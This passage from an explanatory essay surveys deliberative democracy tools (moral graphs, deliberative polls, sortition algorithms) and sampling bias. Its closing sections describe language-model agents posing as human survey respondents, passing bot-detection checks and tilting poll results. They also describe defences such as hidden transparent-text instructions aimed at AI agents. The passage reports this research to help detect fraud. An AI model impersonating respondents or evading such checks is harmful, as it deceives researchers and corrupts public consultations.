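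*Moral graphs* are another part, and people have tried them at some scale. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes them as a better way to decide how AI systems should behave than asking people which answers they prefer. A language model interviews each participant about what they value in a particular situation, such as when someone asks a chatbot for advice about abortion. Participants then judge which of the resulting values is wiser in that situation. Each value is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one to another means participants considered the second wiser.

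The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes the first trial, which OpenAI funded and which involved 500 people sampled to represent the US population. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought abortion advice, often rose to the top without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert.

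The interviews get closer to people's reasons than an "agree" button does, and comparing values gives people a chance to learn from other people's. But people can feel well represented without having coherent views, and the graph doesn't check whether the values a person endorses fit their judgements about cases. Combining comparisons also raises a version of the problem that Hana, Ivan and Jo face. Moen notes that List and Pettit's result parallels the economist Kenneth Arrow's older theorem about rankings. With three values, one majority could consider B wiser than A, another C wiser than B, and a third A wiser than C, which would leave no wisest value.

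The same researchers announced a successor programme, Full-Stack Alignment, in July 2025. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the programme aims to align both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. That is a much wider goal than improving the graph.

### A session that combines the parts

The following hypothetical session draws on the work described above. No platform runs it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The topic is again whether to ban factory farming.

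1. Everyone judges the same ten cases, such as a farmer who keeps hens in cages too small to turn around in, and records how sure they are. Using the same cases for everyone avoids the shortage of overlapping votes in Polis.
2. A language model interviews each participant about what matters to them in these cases and helps them put it into a principle. The participant also sees rival principles, some from other participants and some from philosophers who disagree with one another, and chooses which to try out.
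3. Software compares the person's judgements with their principle, using an argument map that moderators drafted beforehand. It shows them one conflict at a time. They can change the judgement, change the principle, reject the link on the map or leave the conflict open, and they write a sentence explaining why.
4. The participant reads an objection to their position by someone who rejects it, and a short factual briefing that people on both sides have checked. The platform varies the order of objections between participants, so that researchers can see whether the order affects where people end up.
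5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a full round changes nothing or the participant has completed three rounds. Any conflicts that remain stay on the record.
6. Software checks the most widely supported statements for contradictions. If it finds one, participants see which majorities produced it, discuss it in small groups and vote again. Each person marks whether a changed vote is a change of mind or a compromise.

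The convener would publish people's first and final judgements, the reasons they gave for changing them, and the positions they ended up with, including positions that only a few people held. Readers could then tell whether people had kept a view after hearing objections or whether nobody had questioned it.

The argument map is probably the weakest part of this design. Software can find only the conflicts that the map contains, so a moderator could steer people's revisions, without writing any biased statements, by including links that expose conflicts in one side's views and leaving out those that expose conflicts in the other's. Because participants can reject a bad link but won't notice a missing one, people on each side should be able to add links before the session opens.

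## Whether taking part makes judgements more considered

The evidence so far on whether taking part makes people reflect comes from tools already in use and from deliberative polling, an older method that gives participants much more time and information than Polis does.

A typical visit to Polis lasts about four minutes and includes 28 votes, and in Gelauff's data only about 8.5% of participants come back. Those who return may have thought about the question in between. Half of them returned within 15 hours, and return visits cluster at intervals of one, two, three and four days. Gelauff points out that people tend to be active at the same hours each day, which is enough to produce this clustering without any overnight reflection.

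Gelauff also timed individual votes in 155 conversations. On statements of similar length and controversy, participants took 10.1% longer to vote against the majority than with it. Votes against the majority were slower in 153 of the conversations. If a vote takes eight or nine seconds, 10% is less than a second. Of the votes against the majority, 24.9% took over ten seconds, compared with 18.1% of votes with it, but there was no such difference in the share taking over 60 seconds. People seem to hesitate briefly rather than think the matter through. The hesitation may also have little to do with being in a minority. Most statements draw more agreement than disagreement, so a vote against the majority is usually a "disagree", and people may be slower to reject a statement than to accept it.

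The time someone takes to vote is weak evidence of how much they have reflected. Someone who has worried about eating meat for years can express a considered judgement in three seconds, and a vote that takes a minute may only mean the person was interrupted. Session length does limit how much reflection the visit itself can have added. Comparing votes before and after taking part would be better evidence, but Polis never prompts participants to vote again on the same statement.

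### Participants' own accounts

Researchers can also ask people whether they reflected. *Digital democracy design for climate resilience*, a 2026 poster by Quinn, describes two Australian cases, one about staff air travel at the University of Melbourne and the other about preparing an urban district for extreme heat. Many participants learned from other people's comments, reconsidered who was responsible for acting, and thought about what could be done. The evidence includes 345 surveys from before the conversations, 113 from afterwards, and 19 interviews.

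These 286 participants were unusually active. Many came back several times, and the group cast more than 39,000 votes over several weeks, or about 136 per person. Only a tenth of Gelauff's participants cast that many in their first session. The cases therefore suggest that Polis can prompt reflection in committed people, but they are weak evidence of what happens in a four-minute visit.

In self-reports, people may tell researchers what they think the researchers hope to hear, and those who found the process worthwhile are more likely to fill in a second survey. There was also no comparison group, so university staff might have reconsidered their flights simply because they were invited to discuss them, even if they had not voted.

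### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s to find out what a public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. As Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. A random sample of the public answers a survey before receiving any information.
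2. Participants read briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views have checked it for accuracy and balance.
3. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator makes sure the discussion covers both sides and gives no opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.

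Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without reading the material or joining the discussions. Nobody asks the participants to reach agreement, and there is no show of hands.

This gives people much of what Rawls required for a considered judgement, including a careful inquiry into the facts and a hearing for each side. It doesn't remove their personal stake in the outcome. It also costs far more per person than a Polis conversation.

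### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered US voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. Each participant stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 people answered much the same surveys at home.

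Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised between the parties. These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
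| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 3.25 → 3.15 | 6.90 → 6.09 | 3.66 → 2.94 |
| A Green New Deal | 3.50 → 2.96 | 8.10 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the two parties' averages moved significantly closer together, while the control group hardly changed. These are very large shifts for four days. On both immigration proposals in the table, however, Democrats became more extreme, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

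The shifts didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the weekend, participants had moved most of the way back to their original scores, and the remaining change largely disappeared when they were compared with the control group.

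The researchers argue that this reversal is no problem for consultation, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair if the government needs advice now, but for reflective equilibrium it matters more why people changed back. The survey answers can't distinguish someone who forgot the arguments and returned to an old opinion, losing a considered judgement, from someone who later heard a better argument and may have formed a new one.

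Some other effects lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, so they probably picked it up later on their own. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers could trace only a small part of this difference to changes in policy views over the weekend, which they estimated raised the chance of voting for Biden by about two percentage points. Greater political engagement may well help people reflect later, but it doesn't mean that their views are already more considered.

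### Opinion mixing

Average ratings may not show who changed their mind. Suppose three people rate a ban on factory farming 2, 5 and 8, and after a discussion the ratings are 4, 5 and 6. The first and third people may have moved towards the middle, leaving the order unchanged. Or the first person, who opposed the ban, may now be its strongest supporter at 6, while the third has dropped to 4. The average and the spread are the same in both cases, but only the second suggests that people reconsidered.

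Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reordering "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's τ (tau). The measure looks at every pair of participants and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before the discussion still does afterwards:

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs**

A τ of 1 means nobody changed places, and −1 means the order reversed completely. In the example, the drift towards the middle gives 1 and the swap gives −1.

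The data come from three events on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs deliberative polls over video without a human moderator. Participants queue to speak, software limits the length of each turn and privately nudges quiet people to contribute, and the group votes on when to move on. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform in detail. Two of the events were international and were held with Meta. The third, Shaping Our Future, involved 38 US colleges and universities and had no control group.

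| | Bullying in the metaverse, 2022 | Generative AI, 2023 | Shaping Our Future, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 | 617 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 | None |
| Opinion questions | 71 | 44 | 8 |
| Median τ, deliberators | 0.248 | 0.327 | – |
| Median τ, control group | 0.296 | 0.385 | – |
| Questions on which deliberators mixed more | 69 | 41 | – |

The effect is consistent across the two years, but it is small compared with the reordering that happens without deliberation. When τ is converted back into pairs, deliberators reversed the order of about 38 in every 100 pairs in 2022, compared with 35 in the control group. In 2023 the figures were 34 and 31. Most of the reordering therefore comes from people answering the same question differently on two occasions, whether or not they took part in a discussion.

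The study also shows why a control group is needed to judge whether deliberation reduces disagreement. Opinions in the control groups became less spread out on almost every question, so answering a survey twice seems to reduce disagreement by itself. Among deliberators in 2022, disagreement grew on 39% of the questions, so discussion can increase disagreement as well as reduce it.

Goyal and colleagues left out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, because they could not measure a change in rating. In the 2022 event, the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among deliberators but only from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. Some people evidently formed a view for the first time. This is arguably the clearest case of discussion producing a judgement, but τ does not measure it.

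### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Even when deliberation leaves people divided, it can make their views easier to combine. Suppose a town is choosing between coal, gas and wind power, and its residents form three equal groups:

- The first prefers coal to gas and gas to wind.
- The second prefers gas to wind and wind to coal.
- The third prefers wind to coal and coal to gas.

Two-thirds of residents prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the town's votes can decide the outcome.

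Suppose residents then discuss the options and come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. The third group still ranks wind first but, because they care about cleanliness, they now rank gas second and coal last. Nobody has changed their first choice, but gas now beats each of the others by two to one.

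The residents' preferences have become *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Majority votes then can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite wins. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call agreement on such a line "meta-agreement", in which people agree on what the dispute is about without agreeing on the answer.

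A large population will never be perfectly single-peaked, so the researchers measured how close it comes:

**S = m / n**

Here n is the number of people and m is the size of the largest group whose preferences all fit a single line. A circle becomes less likely as S rises. In the energy example, S rises from 2/3 to 1.

Using data from several deliberative polls, List and colleagues found that S rose after deliberation. S is the largest share of participants whose preferences fit a common ordering of the options, with each person liking options less the further they are from their favourite. It rose more on issues that people hadn't already discussed much and among participants who knew more about the issue at the end. Substantive agreement didn't generally increase, so people weren't just converging on one answer.

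This result could also arise without meta-agreement if people learned how politicians they trust rank the options and copied them, without thinking about costs or emissions. The stronger effect among knowledgeable participants counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who know more about an issue may also know more about where politicians stand.

A single-peaked set of preferences also isn't necessarily more considered. If the options for farming run from no regulation, through welfare standards, to a complete ban, an animal-rights activist might want a ban most and welfare standards least, because they think standards make people comfortable with eating meat. That ranking isn't single-peaked, but it may come from long reflection. Moral disputes often involve more than one consideration, and a discussion that arranges the options along one line could make voting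 easier by leaving some considerations out.

### Learning, conformity, framing and dropout

Opinions change in deliberative polls, but people may change their minds for reasons other than good arguments.

Supporters of deliberation favour learning as the explanation. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested this in a 2002 deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. The 133 participants considered two local issues, the future of the airport and whether towns should share some of their tax revenue. Half the groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the rest discussed tax first. Everyone answered a survey between the two discussions. By then they had all received the briefing material on both issues but had discussed only one, so a difference between the halves should reflect the discussion and the expert session that went with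 it.

Discussion accounted for much of the overall change in opinion on one issue but not on the other. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion matters more for issues people haven't already talked about. In 2021, Fishkin and colleagues cited the experiment as evidence that information alone changes few minds, but its mixed results only partly support that claim.

Conformity is harder to rule out. Because the survey is confidential, nobody has to defend an unpopular answer in front of the group, but after a weekend with the same dozen people, someone might sincerely adopt the group's view without good reason. Goyal and colleagues treat opinion mixing as a sign of real reconsideration because people who all drift towards the average keep their order. But they calculated τ across everyone in an event, and people talk only to those in their own room. Suppose one room's average is 2 and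 another's is 9. Someone who starts at 6 in the first room and someone who starts at 5 in the second each move halfway towards their own room's average. They end at 4 and 7, so their order has reversed even though each only moved towards their room's view.

Language models rated 6,232 spoken statements from the Shaping Our Future transcripts for whether they supported the proposal, gave examples or anecdotes, and added anything new. When statements in a room were on average one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the room's opinion rose by an extra 1.6 points out of 10. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples, including among participants who had said nothing on the topic. Whether statements added anything new made no clear difference.

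If people were simply conforming, examples wouldn't obviously matter, so this finding is modest evidence that they respond to reasons. However, a moving anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason, and the rating didn't distinguish the two. Participants may also have made up their minds while reading the briefing material, then spoken accordingly. A better test would use the random assignment to rooms to check whether people move towards their own room's starting average, and whether they still do when the arguments made there are weak.

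These studies test framing by the briefing material less than any other explanation. Advisers check the material for balance, but they still decide which arguments it includes. The Stanford platform also shows those arguments on screen during the discussion, and some of its nudges suggest ones the group has neglected. The control groups in America in One Room and both Meta events received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so comparing participants with them can't separate the effects of the two. Organisers could test for framing by giving different groups different briefings, each approved by its own balanced panel, and comparing the groups' conclusions.

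Moderators steering participants' opinions is less of a worry. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet with a moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

Dropout could create the appearance of change if people who disliked the process left before the final survey. In America in One Room, all but three participants completed the weekend and the exit survey. In the later surveys, the remaining participants and controls differed in age, education, party and similar characteristics by about as much as they had at the start. Dropout therefore probably does not explain the gap in voting, although the groups could have differed in ways that nobody measured. Dropout is a greater concern for the 2022 Meta event, where Goyal and colleagues could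 analyse only the 6,342 people who completed both surveys, about 81% of the 7,863 whom the platform assigned to at least one room.

The New Haven design also deals with the related problem that people who agree to deliberate may be unusually open to changing their minds. Both halves had agreed to come, so this openness can't explain a difference between them. A Norwegian study on the Stanford platform used the same idea, comparing two groups that discussed different topics.

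### How much of the evidence concerns moral questions

Nearly all of these studies were about policies. The New Haven participants discussed an airport and local taxes. Shaping Our Future covered the electoral college, ranked-choice voting, a climate corps, the minimum wage, cash grants and a wealth tax, and the 2022 Meta event covered topics such as automatic speech detection and whether moderators in virtual spaces should be visible. Many of these questions have a moral side, and admitting refugees certainly does, but a person's answer also depends on what they expect a policy to do. If a Republican stopped wanting to cut refugee numbers, his rating would change in the same way whether he had come to care more about refugees or had learned that they commit fewer crimes than he had assumed.

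Farrar and colleagues suggest two ways in which deliberation might change a policy opinion. People may see more clearly what their existing values imply, or they may weigh those values differently, perhaps thinking more about the public interest and less about their own. The first resembles revising a judgement in reflective equilibrium, and the second resembles revising a principle. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people about principles as well as policies, before and after deliberation, and check whether each person's answers fit together better afterwards.

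The New Haven design would suit such a test of Polis. Researchers could recruit people for a study of two moral topics, then randomly assign half to a Polis conversation on one topic, such as farming, and half to a conversation on the other, such as end-of-life care. Afterwards, everyone would judge cases and principles on both topics. If voting on statements about farming makes people's views on farming more coherent, the farming group should contradict themselves less often on that topic than those who spent the same few minutes voting on end-of-life care.

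## Who takes part and whom the results represent

The results describe only the people who took part, even if taking part makes their judgements more considered. If a Polis report shows 70% agreement with a statement, that means 70% of the people who voted on that statement agreed with it. How well this figure represents a whole population depends on whom the convener invites, who comes, who votes on which statements, and who writes the statements.

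The convener of a Polis conversation decides who hears about it. Organisers who try to reach everyone still miss people. For a survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Census Bureau drew households at random but could contact only those whose mobile number or email address it had, about 81% of its list. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses a similar problem in Germany, where towns keep the population registers and organisers must first choose which towns get letters.

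Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2 to 5% of people invited to join a citizens' panel agree, and that those who agree differ from the rest. The format also affects who can take part. Enríquez and colleagues point out that public meetings favour people with time and confidence over shift workers and working parents. Meeting online spares carers the journey, but Gelauff and colleagues warn that it can exclude people who have no quiet room or struggle with the technology.

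Some participants vote far more than others. In Gelauff's data, the votes that the most active tenth of participants cast in their first session make up more than a fifth of all votes, while those of the least active quarter make up under 3%. A statement's agreement rate therefore reflects the views of frequent voters more heavily.

Even fewer people wrote the statements, since about 84% of participants submitted none. Although voters can reject statements they dislike, they have no way to support a view that nobody has written down.

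These gaps compound, so a small group that is half as likely as others to hear about a conversation, and half as likely to join after hearing about it, ends up with about a quarter of its proportional share of participants.

### Why 10,000 volunteers can be worse than 500 random people

Suppose a city has a million adults and exactly half of them want to ban factory farming. The convener posts an open link to the conversation. Supporters of a ban care more about the topic, so 1.2% of them take part, compared with 0.8% of opponents. That gives 6,000 supporters and 4,000 opponents, so 60% of participants support a ban, ten points more than in the city as a whole.

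If the convener instead picks 500 adults at random and all of them answer, the result will be within about 4.4 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. The chance that it is off by ten points or more is below one in 100,000.

A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled, not for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. The usual margin for 10,000 people is one percentage point, which makes the volunteers' result look more precise than the random sample's. If ten times as many people joined in the same proportions, the margin would be even smaller, but the result would still be 60%.

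Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use a formula that splits the error into three parts:

**error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ**

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the view in question. In the example, the square root is 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so an error of 0.1 requires a ρ of only 0.02. The 10,000 volunteers are about as informative as 25 people chosen at random, because a random sample of 25 also has a typical error of ten points.

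Real surveys have gone wrong in this way. In 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose, and Bradley and colleagues compared the answers with official records:

| Survey | Responses each time | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Bureau | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos panel | 1,000 | 4 points |

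For one period in April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, argues that the survey was meant to spot trends and compare places, which requires large samples. This is fair for surveys whose bias stays roughly constant, but the Facebook survey's error grew over the spring, so it also overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

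A large open conversation can be defended in a similar way. It is useful for discovering views and arguments, since one person is enough to contribute a new one, but it is a poor way to measure how common a view is. Comparing the percentages who agree with two statements is safer than relying on either percentage alone, provided that the people who did not take part would have shifted both by about the same amount.

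### Quotas and weights

One remedy for an unrepresentative sample is a quota panel. A survey company selects people from a large pool of volunteers until the sample has the right proportions of women, young people, graduates and other groups. Anthropic used a representative panel of about 1,000 US adults when it drew up a public constitution for its language model. Quota panels correct the most visible imbalances, such as the excess of young men among Moral Machine players.

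Matching a sample to the population doesn't correct for people's reasons for volunteering. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 2024 US election survey of 60,000 people. The survey company had drawn adults at random from census data and matched each one to the most similar person in its pool of volunteers. The survey still underestimated Donald Trump's vote share, by about 12 points in a typical state even among people confirmed to have voted. The 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted his share there about as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would have.

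The other common remedy is weighting, which counts some answers more than others. In the Census Bureau's vaccine survey, 14% of respondents in one wave had no more than a high-school education, compared with 39% of adults. Correcting for education alone would mean counting each of their answers about 2.8 times (39/14). After weighting, the survey matched the population on education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high by May. Weighting works only if the less educated people who answer resemble those who don't, which probably wasn't the case here.

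Pollsters can sometimes check this assumption. When the 2024 survey's weights included how people had actually voted, the bias largely disappeared, but this weighting required knowing the election result. Chooi also corrected the 2024 figures using the survey's error in 2016, which cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. Nobody can do this for the statement "Killing animals for food is wrong", because nobody has ever counted the whole population's views on it.

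The small Axios-Ipsos panel did better mainly because of how its organisers recruited people. They wrote to randomly chosen addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them. The panel needed much less weighting than the two larger surveys. Polis conveners who want to report percentages would do better to spend money on this kind of recruitment than on attracting more participants.

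### Selection by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by lot, a practice known as sortition. They send thousands of letters to random people, and software draws the panel from those who volunteer. The panel should resemble the population and every volunteer should have the same chance of a place, but these two aims conflict.

Suppose 100 people volunteer for a panel with 20 places. Of these volunteers, 70% are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. If every volunteer had the same 20% chance of selection, the panel would have about 14 graduates. To match the population, the panel can have only seven, so each graduate has a 10% chance of a place and each non-graduate a 43% chance.

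Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021) that existing software created far more than necessary. One widely used algorithm, which they call LEGACY, added people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. It almost never chose people whose characteristics were all overrepresented among the volunteers.

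Their replacement, LEXIMIN, keeps the quotas and makes the lowest chance as high as possible. It then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. They compared the two methods on ten real pools, including these four:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
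| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Greater willingness to volunteer cannot make up for the low chances of selection that LEGACY gives some people. In a typical pool, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To offset this, such people would have to volunteer 100 times as often as everyone else, which is impossible when the average response rate is already 2 to 5%.

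LEXIMIN evens out chances among volunteers, though, and most citizens never volunteer. The 2020 paper by Flanigan and colleagues aims to give every *citizen* a similar chance, counting from before the letters go out. If qᵢ is the probability that person i volunteers when invited, the software selects volunteer i with a probability proportional to

**1 / qᵢ**

A volunteer from a group in which 1% of people accept the invitation is five times as likely to be selected as a volunteer from a group in which 5% accept. The method deliberately gives volunteers unequal chances in order to be fair to citizens. It depends on estimates of qᵢ, each person's probability of accepting, which are based on characteristics such as age and education. If people who distrust the government rarely volunteer, and distrust isn't among those characteristics, the method will underrepresent them. It also can't represent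 people who would never accept.

Even when volunteers have equal chances of selection, two of them may be almost certain to serve together, or may never do so. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note in *Maximally Random Sortition* that this can happen under LEXIMIN because it draws from a short list of possible panels. Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing names from a hat and starting again until the quotas were met, but that would take far too long, so the software uses a shortcut, which worked on 78 of 86 real cases. Its panels tended to be more diverse in combinations of characteristics, such as age and education, but individual chances were less equal than under LEXIMIN. De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that takes target chances for each volunteer and randomises as much as those allow.

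Organisers can let volunteers check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, software prepared 1,000 panels, and each volunteer could see how many they were on. Lottery machines then drew three digits to pick one of the panels.

### Representative people and representative arguments

A panel can match the population on every quota and still miss an argument. Quotas usually cover traits such as age, sex and education, and people who share all of these can still disagree about the moral status of animals. If 5% of people hold a view, there is about a one in five chance that a random panel of 30 includes none of them. For a discussion group of 13, the chance is about one in two. A participant who holds the view may also stay silent or explain it badly.

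Organisers therefore have to look for arguments separately. They can invite advocates to address the panel, as deliberative polls do in their expert sessions, or take statements from an open Polis conversation. The Stanford platform's nudges make a neglected argument more likely to come up, but only if somebody has put it on the platform's list. The participant who raises it also may not believe it.

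Whether moral claims should count in proportion to their support depends on what the count is for. When a group has to decide something, giving each person one vote treats them as equals, and a view with more supporters has a better claim to prevail. But more votes don't make an argument sounder. If one person out of 10,000 notices that a proposed rule would harm people who are already old, everyone else needs to hear that objection, even if it gets few votes.

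The number of people who hold a moral view can be some evidence for it if they have thought about the question independently, but often they haven't. Enríquez and colleagues list "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat sources that repeat one another as if they were independent, among the obstacles to deliberation. If 6,000 people arrive through the same campaign's email and agree with its main claim, their agreement may provide little more evidence than the email did. A fair report would give the headcount for each view and list the arguments separately, without ranking them by popularity.

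Headcounts also leave out everyone who can't take part. The vaccine surveys covered only adults, and weighting can't scale up answers that people never gave. Children and future generations have interests in many of these decisions, but they can be counted only if somebody speaks for them, and organisers would have to choose who does.

### One person, one cookie

All of this assumes that each participant is one person. But unless the convener requires a login, Polis identifies participants only by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can vote again, and two people who share a computer may count as one.

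One person could easily pose as many participants in Polis. The software places a participant in an opinion group after seven votes, which take about a minute at the typical pace, so someone could create 30 fake participants in half an hour. Added to the median conversation, which has 332 participants, they would make up about 8% of the total. If they all voted alike, they would form a tight cluster on the map. If the software then made that cluster its own opinion group, its disagree votes could sharply lower any statement's group-informed consensus score.

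Requiring a login makes this harder, but it also takes more effort from participants and reduces their anonymity. People with unpopular moral views have the most reason to worry about losing anonymity. A convener can reduce the problem by having a separate organisation check identities and issue one-time codes, so that whoever holds the votes doesn't have participants' names.

### Fake participants

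Language models can now vote in place of people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers whole surveys. It gives each fake respondent an age, income, education and home state, remembers earlier answers, and types with realistic typos. In 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless people and bots, it passed 99.8%. On one question, where the instructions were for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also tilt a poll's results when instructed to. A Polis conversation would be an easier target than a survey, since participants do little more than click one of three buttons.

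In their unpublished *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey is much easier than avoiding removal from a survey company's panel. Panels keep long-term records of each member's identity, devices and behaviour, and look for coordinated accounts. One co-author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. A convener who shares an open Polis link lacks this protection, because Polis keeps none of those records by default.

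Estimates of how common AI respondents are vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outside researchers test its detection tool.

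*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how often AI agents answer online surveys. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched complete the survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with most between 8 and 20%. Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so these rates aren't direct counts of AI agents.

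The suspect responses raised the average rating on a moral question. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the verified humans. Without the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the verified humans' rating.

Some of the defences that worked rely on how software reads a page. Researchers can hide an instruction in transparent text, which an AI agent reads but a person doesn't see. They can also ask something that almost no human could answer, or check whether typing is unnaturally fast and even. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes showing a number that stands out from its background only when it moves. In its trials, 99.5% of 182 people could read the number and none of the AI models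 could. But newer models may be able to read it, and the test would exclude people with poor sight.

One agent passed every test that Zhang and colleagues tried it on, but its designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, so nobody would use it to earn a $1 payment. However, a lobby group that wanted to sway a public consultation could easily afford about $6,000 for 1,000 fake participants. Conveners should therefore vary their tests and keep them secret, and for important decisions they should also verify identities.

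Real people can also use AI for part of the work, which Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish from full delegation in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They also describe a spillover effect, in which people behave differently because they suspect other participants are using AI. In one pilot study, 45% of their participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on one major platform said they used language models for open questions, and that the resulting answers were more alike than answers people wrote alone.

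Someone who asks a chatbot for the best objection to their view may reach a more considered judgement, and someone writing in a second language may express theirs better with its help. But if many participants let the same model word their statements, a conversation could lose the unusual reasons that make open submission worthwhile.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers openly use language models as respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and ask how that person would answer. A set of such answers is called a "silicon sample", and it costs almost nothing compared with a survey.

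Silicon samples are best at broad patterns. They can reproduce overall results from US political surveys, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that language models predict fairly well which attitudes go together across a population. Models are also better at describing the spread of opinion in a group than at reproducing it by simulating one person at a time.

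The same review of earlier work reports that simulated people vary too little and that models turn groups into caricatures. One study found that models answer "too consistently", and another found that a conventional statistical method with no language model matched the best simulated respondents. Because Polis looks for clusters, a group simulated with too little variation would form a neat cluster even if its real members disagreed. Overly consistent answers would also make a public look closer to reflective equilibrium than it is.

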